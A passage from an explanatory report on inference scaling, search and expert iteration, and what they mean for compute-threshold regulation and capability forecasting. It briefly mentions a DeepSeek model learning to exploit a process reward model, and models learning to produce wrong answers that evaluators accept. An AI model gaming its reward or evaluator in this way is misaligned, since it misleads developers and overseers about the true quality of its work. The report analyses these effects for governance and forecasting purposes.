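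Ruiloba Portilla replies that training thresholds remain useful. He estimates that it takes 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute to match one order of magnitude more training compute. Each order of magnitude of inference is therefore worth about 0.71 of training, which is almost exactly Ord's rate. They disagree about how large an increase in inference the rate holds for. Because scores level off in Ruiloba Portilla's data, a 10,000-fold increase in inference might achieve little more than a 100-fold one.

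Ord accepts that current methods often plateau, but expects developers to keep pushing the plateaus back. The data can't show whether they will, because Ruiloba Portilla did not study repeated sampling with a filter, which has the widest trade-off in Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates, provided that checking takes few resources. Ord's example is therefore plausible for finding software vulnerabilities, but much less plausible for work that nobody can check quickly.

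Heavy search is also more practical for rare use than for mass use, since an answer that normally costs one cent would cost $100 with 10,000 times the compute. A threshold on training compute is therefore least effective against a small group with a narrow goal and results that are easy to check. The threshold still identifies the models likely to be most capable overall, because models above it also improve with more compute at inference.

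Ord later softened his conclusion. In his February essay, he predicted that inference scaling would "derail" governance by compute thresholds. In the version he wrote for the research organisation GovAI that October, he described it as a complication and saw no need to abandon the thresholds.

He suggests adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ operations, for models given the extra training needed to use a lot of inference compute. This would cover OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model trained with about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the European threshold. But this would complicate the rule, and regulators would have to decide which kinds of training count.

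Regulators could also use capability tests with large inference budgets. European law already lets the AI Office designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, regardless of its training compute. Ord says California's law does not allow this.

### When developers use search in training

Ord's GovAI report separates the inference a company uses to serve customers from the inference it uses to train better models, because the two create different problems for governments.

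If a model needs 100 times as much compute per answer, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. The first systems to match human workers might then cost more than the workers, which would give governments time to study them before they spread. Stolen weights would be worth less to a rival company, which would still have to pay for the inference, but could be worth more to someone who wants only a few dangerous answers. Companies could also spread the work over many smaller data centres, which are harder for governments to monitor.

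A developer could repeatedly train a language model on the results of its own search, a method called expert iteration that was used for AlphaGo Zero. Ord doesn't know whether this would improve language models much, and says it might work only in subjects such as mathematics, where programs can check the results. Ruiloba Portilla considers expert iteration a more serious challenge to thresholds than search in deployment. Falling inference costs make the necessary training data cheaper, though outsiders can't tell from public data whether companies are using the method.

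Compute used this way counts towards the European threshold, but the obligations that Ord describes begin only when a company places the model on the EU market. A company could run several rounds internally before any outsider saw the result. Ord therefore recommends that companies disclose what their internal systems can do and how they plan to improve them. SB 53 already requires large developers to cover internal use in their frameworks.

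Monitoring may not reveal whether chips are training a model or only running one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that software can currently tell training from inference by their patterns of computation, but warns that the patterns may converge. Training can also involve a lot of inference. Most of AlphaGo Zero's training consisted of running the network rather than updating it, because the program searched before every move in its practice games.

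### Should rules cover more than the model?

Goemans and colleagues argue that governing models alone will work less well as more of the gains come from outside the models, so they want to keep rules for models and add other rules. They distinguish gains from inference compute, from surrounding software and tools, and from restricted assets such as classified data. Developers can anticipate some of these gains before release, but not everything that outsiders will build.

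| What the rules would cover | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Systems built on models | Tests for a coding agent that far outperforms its underlying model | Finding the few systems that matter among thousands |
| Companies | Internal review before a model gets a larger reasoning budget | Little effect on models with published weights |
| Agents | Identity numbers and limits on access | Few good tests of how agents interact |
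| Cloud providers | Alerts for unusual inference use | Privacy law, and legitimate users who also need a lot of compute |

They also recommend preparing society for failures, for instance by having DNA suppliers screen orders. Many of these measures are untested, and Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that some may be impossible. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind. Its parent company would share some responsibility with other firms under rules for downstream systems, but would face new duties as a cloud provider.

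Opponents reply that the base model remains the main constraint, so regulators should focus on it. Goemans and colleagues concede that many of the best-known gains from added software used models at or near the frontier. One example is Google's Big Sleep, which in 2024 became the first agent based on a language model to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. Results on search alone also support the objection, since AlphaProof's earlier networks could not match the final one even with far more search.

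Goemans and colleagues answer that even if only frontier models can reach the highest capabilities, search lets more people reach the levels just below. They cite a method for combining many answers that let Qwen3-4B, a small model with published weights, match OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting. If an ability first becomes dangerous at the frontier, controlling frontier models delays its spread, but search on smaller public models may shorten that delay.

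## What should forecasters infer from these cases?

Controls on frontier models can delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but for less time if search keeps improving the smaller models outside those controls. Search can raise performance over time in three ways. Developers get a one-off gain as adding search to their systems becomes standard. If they keep raising inference budgets, the gain grows with their spending. If they train each new model on what the previous search found, the gain compounds, because each search starts from a better model.

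### The trend each gain would leave

Suppose a benchmark score rises 6 points a year without search, and developers begin to use search in year 2. In the one-off case, search adds 6 points once. In the spending case, each tenfold increase in inference budgets adds 4 points, and budgets grow tenfold a year until the money runs out after year 4. In the compounding case, training on search results adds 1 point in year 2, and this gain doubles each year after that. The table gives the points gained each year.

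| Year | One-off | Spending | Compounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 14 |

On a chart, the one-off gain is a step, the spending gain is a steeper line that later bends back, and the compounding gain curves upwards. But compounding doesn't have to accelerate. The line is just steeper if every round of training adds the same amount, and it levels off if each round adds less than the one before. In year 4 the spending and compounding cases both gain 10 points, so results from that year wouldn't help a forecaster predict year 5.

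Comparing models at a fixed budget separates the two cases earlier, because it removes progress that comes from higher spending. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) makes such a comparison with prices from April 2024 to November 2025, using models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. On GPQA Diamond, holding cost constant cut the rate of progress by about half. At the estimated rates, a score of 50% would rise in a year to 79% if costs could grow, and to 66% if they were held constant.

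Cost mattered much less on a mathematics test based on the AIME exam and on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, although SWE-bench Verified had only 13 data points. As tokens get cheaper, the same money buys more reasoning, so some of the progress that remains at constant cost may still come from extra inference.

Even a clear change of slope can have several explanations. In November 2026 METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speedup. That would be a compounding gain, but a broader one than the gain from training on search results.

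*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running LessWrong thread by a pseudonymous author, suggests instead that Anthropic was getting, a year late, the speedup that OpenAI got from reasoning training in 2024. Each company's slope roughly doubled once and then stayed about constant, as would be expected from a single change in method whose benefits kept growing with investment. A second doubling at either company would be better evidence of compounding.

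### How search results become training data

Developers can repeatedly train a language model on the results of its own search, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero. A checker or evaluator filters out the failed attempts, and the developer may keep only the shortest correct solutions or use the correct solutions to train a smaller model. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time needs 35 tries for a 50% chance of solving it. If training raises its success rate to 50%, one try does as well as 35 did before, so users no longer need to run the search that the developer ran during training.

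Some evidence suggests that language models keep gains like these at low budgets. Epoch AI reports that developers train smaller models to imitate a frontier model's reasoning, and that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2 at its low reasoning setting matched o4-mini at its high setting with about a ninth of the tokens. On the AIME-based test, Gundlach and colleagues found that a model costing $0.10 to run could do about as well as a $1.00 model had three months earlier.

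None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training on search results, because the newer models also had better data, designs and hardware. Epoch AI adds that heavily distilled models (those trained mainly to imitate a stronger one) seem more brittle and tend to do better on benchmarks than their general ability would suggest. A cleaner test would be to train two copies of a model with equal compute, using filtered search results for only one, and then compare them on new problems with the same small compute budget.

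Open-ended tasks are harder because the filter is an evaluator that makes mistakes, and the next model trains on the wrong answers it accepts. Suppose a model is right 1% of the time, and its evaluator accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. About half of the training examples are then wrong. If training still raises the model's success rate to 10%, 92% of the next round's examples are right and the loop speeds up.

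But the model may also learn to write the kind of wrong answer that the evaluator accepts. If the evaluator now accepts 10% of wrong answers instead of 1%, only 53% of the new training examples are right, so the data has hardly improved even though the model is right ten times as often as before. DeepSeek met this problem when its model learned to exploit a process reward model. Reliable feedback on a business plan or a research programme may also take months, so a developer can't collect it for thousands of attempts.

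### Better training or longer reasoning?

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Toby Ord tries to measure how much of the gain from reasoning models would remain at the old inference budget. He compares Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumes is the model Anthropic started from. He plots the newer model's scores at different reasoning lengths and extends the line down to the number of tokens the older model used. He credits any lead the newer model would still have there to reinforcement learning, and the rest of the gain to longer reasoning.

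| Benchmark | Points from training | Points from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ord concedes that the last row is exaggerated, because a straight line fits badly when scores are close to zero or 100%. He thinks longer reasoning would still account for most of the gain if a curve were used instead.

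The main objection is that public comparisons like this confound the two causes, because the models may differ in their base models, in other training and in how testers ran them. Ord replies that any hidden improvement to the base model would make training's share look too large, so correcting for it would strengthen his conclusion.

That reply doesn't address a more basic problem, which is that the two causes depend on each other. Reinforcement learning taught the newer model to use reasoning up to 30 times as long. Nobody knows how the older model would have done with 30 times as many tokens. If it had gained only 5 points on MATH, one could equally well credit training with the other 29. Ord's figures are a reasonable estimate of what users would lose by going back to the old token budget, which is useful to a forecaster, but they don't measure what reinforcement learning contributed.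 They also come from one pair of models, and Ord says comparing successive generations of reasoning models would be more informative.

Redwood Research disputes that rising costs show progress is unsustainable, and proposes measuring a model's cost as a share of what a person would charge for the same task. Suppose one model costs $1 to do a job for which a person would charge $50, and its successor costs $10 to do a $500 job. The cost has risen tenfold, but the share is still 2%, so developers could repeat this kind of progress. If the successor cost $100, the share would be 20%, and another fivefold rise in the share would make the model as expensive as a person. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the repeatable kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the Mathematical Olympiad. Its charts illustrate the idea with invented data and don't yet measure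 actual progress.

### How long until an expensive result is affordable?

Estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper vary widely. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Costs can fall much faster in individual cases. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did roughly as well for $0.0004, according to *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026). That is about an 80-fold fall a year, six times Roodman's average rate.

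Gundlach and colleagues estimate that prices usually fall 5- to 10-fold a year. Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) adjusts the listed prices of thousands of models for quality and finds a fall of only about 2-fold a year. Du's *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that the price per token halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models but showed no clear trend for flagship models. Better chips alone raise performance per dollar by 49% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

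Suppose a search costs $10,000 today and its result is worth $100, so the price must fall by a factor of 100 before the search breaks even. If prices fall by a factor of r each year, that takes ln 100 / ln r years.

| Rate taken from | Yearly fall | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman, cost of a given score | 13× | 1.8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, cost of a given score | 5–10× | 2.0–2.9 years |
| Zhu, prices adjusted for quality | 2.1× | 6.3 years |
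| Du, tokens from the cheapest models | 1.9× | 7.3 years |
| Epoch AI, chips only | 1.5× | 11.5 years |

The rates at the top include gains from better models, so they suit a forecaster asking when any model will produce the result cheaply. The chip rate suits someone planning to run an existing open-weight model with exactly the same search, although better software for running the model would make this affordable sooner.

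The faster estimates rely on benchmarks, which is a weakness. When Zhu excluded benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the yearly rate of decline changed by two thirds, while the ranking of models barely moved. The rate also depends on the level of difficulty. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of achieving GPQA scores in the highest range fell 31-fold a year, while the price for the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. The wait would be 1.3 years at the first rate and almost nine at the second.

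Users' bills may not fall. Zhu finds that the price per completed task has stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rises 3- to 18-fold a year. The cost of a fixed level of performance can still fall rapidly, since people keep moving to more capable models. Cottier points out in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that testers face both trends. The newest abilities are getting more expensive to evaluate, and may soon afterwards be cheap enough for almost anyone to use.

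Some costs don't fall when AI gets cheaper. If $500 of the $10,000 pays an expert to check the answers, cheaper models can't bring the total below $500, so producing a result worth $100 will lose money until someone finds a cheaper way to check it.

### Kaplan on progress at Anthropic

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

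Trends in pretraining loss, algorithmic progress and total training compute are not evidence that search caused capability gains. Pretraining loss is measured without search or long reasoning, so when it falls, the model itself has improved. Algorithmic progress can include better designs, better data and training on search results, and total training compute doesn't show how much each contributed.

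The total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), which cites a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish. It therefore limits how much searching the models can have done during their own training, though it may not limit the searching that earlier models did to produce training data. A reply in the same thread adds that the word "most" is consistent with the strongest Claude models having used more than 10²⁶ operations.

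Forecasters who extrapolate algorithmic progress and then add a bonus for search risk counting the same gain twice, because the trend may already include it.

### How much unused capability is there?

Some AI safety researchers believe that today's models could do far more than anyone has yet got them to do. People discovered most of GPT-3's known capabilities after OpenAI released it. Companies move on to the next model before fully exploring the current one, and people keep finding better prompts, tools and ways of sampling. On this view, a model might already be past a danger threshold when an evaluation first shows it getting close.

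Sceptics answer that reinforcement learning has already brought out most of the easily reached abilities. The highest reasoning settings are expensive, and the returns to spending more with existing methods look modest. One sceptical guess, made when GPT-5 was new, is that vast inference spending could bring capabilities forward by 6 to 12 months, but at an impractical price. Sceptics accept that there may be more unused ability in messy tasks without clear success criteria, where companies have put in less effort than in programming.

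The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because the same unused capability can sound large as a multiple of task length and small as months of progress. With the UK AI Security Institute's larger token limit, the best models could complete cybersecurity tasks about seven times as long, which is 2.8 doublings. That equals 13 months of progress at the institute's earlier estimate of 4.7 months per doubling, or 6 to 8 months at the faster pace of the newest models.

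Forecasters can test whether large reserves exist by giving the best model from 18 months ago everything people have learned since about prompting, tools and search. If the reserves exist, that model should come close to today's models. In a similar test, AlphaProof's earlier networks didn't match the final one with any amount of search the team tried. One failure in theorem proving doesn't settle the question for other fields, but the burden of proof is on those who think the reserves are large enough to replace a new generation of models.

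### Forecasting gains from later techniques

Davidson and colleagues' survey found many techniques that improve performance as much as using more than 5 times the training compute would. Researchers who tried to extend such estimates into a trend over time concluded that the data were too thin and that the field needed new experiments. It is also unclear how well techniques combine. Two techniques that are each equivalent to 5 times the compute might together be equivalent to 25 times, or still only 5 if both correct the same mistakes. An average over ordinary benchmarks may also be a poor guide to dangerous abilities.

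*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) forecasts agents' benchmark scores without estimating the effect of each technique. It backtests six methods by fitting each to older results and checking its predictions against newer ones. Some methods predict a benchmark score directly from training compute or release date. Others first predict a general measure of ability, such as an Elo rating from human comparisons, and then convert it into a score. A forecast from release dates assumes that search and tools will keep improving at their past pace. It would miss the gain from a new technique that worked unusually well, and it would be too high if spending on inference stopped growing.

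### A procedure for one forecast

Forecasters can do better by looking at one task at a time. For example, a model might correctly fix a particular software bug in 1% of attempts, at $2 an attempt, for a company that would pay $40 for a fix.

1. *Identify the evaluator.* Here it is the company's test suite, which costs almost nothing to run. If the only judge is a person, or another model with the same blind spots, expect little from search.
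2. *Measure its accuracy on wrong answers.* If the tests accept every correct fix and 0.1% of wrong ones, 91% of accepted fixes are correct. If they accept 5% of wrong ones, only 17% are, and the forecast can stop here until someone writes better tests.
3. *Work out the unused budget.* The company can afford 20 attempts, which give an 18% chance of at least one correct fix. An even chance takes 69 attempts, or $138. The forecaster should check with a few larger runs that success really keeps rising, because a bug that the model can never fix looks much the same after 20 failures.
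4. *Apply a cost trend.* The price has to fall by a factor of about 3.5. That takes six months at Roodman's rate, nine months if prices fall 5-fold a year, and 20 months at Zhu's rate.

If developers are also training new models on verified fixes, the 1% success rate per attempt may rise before the price falls. At 3.4%, the company's 20 attempts would already give it an even chance of at least one success.
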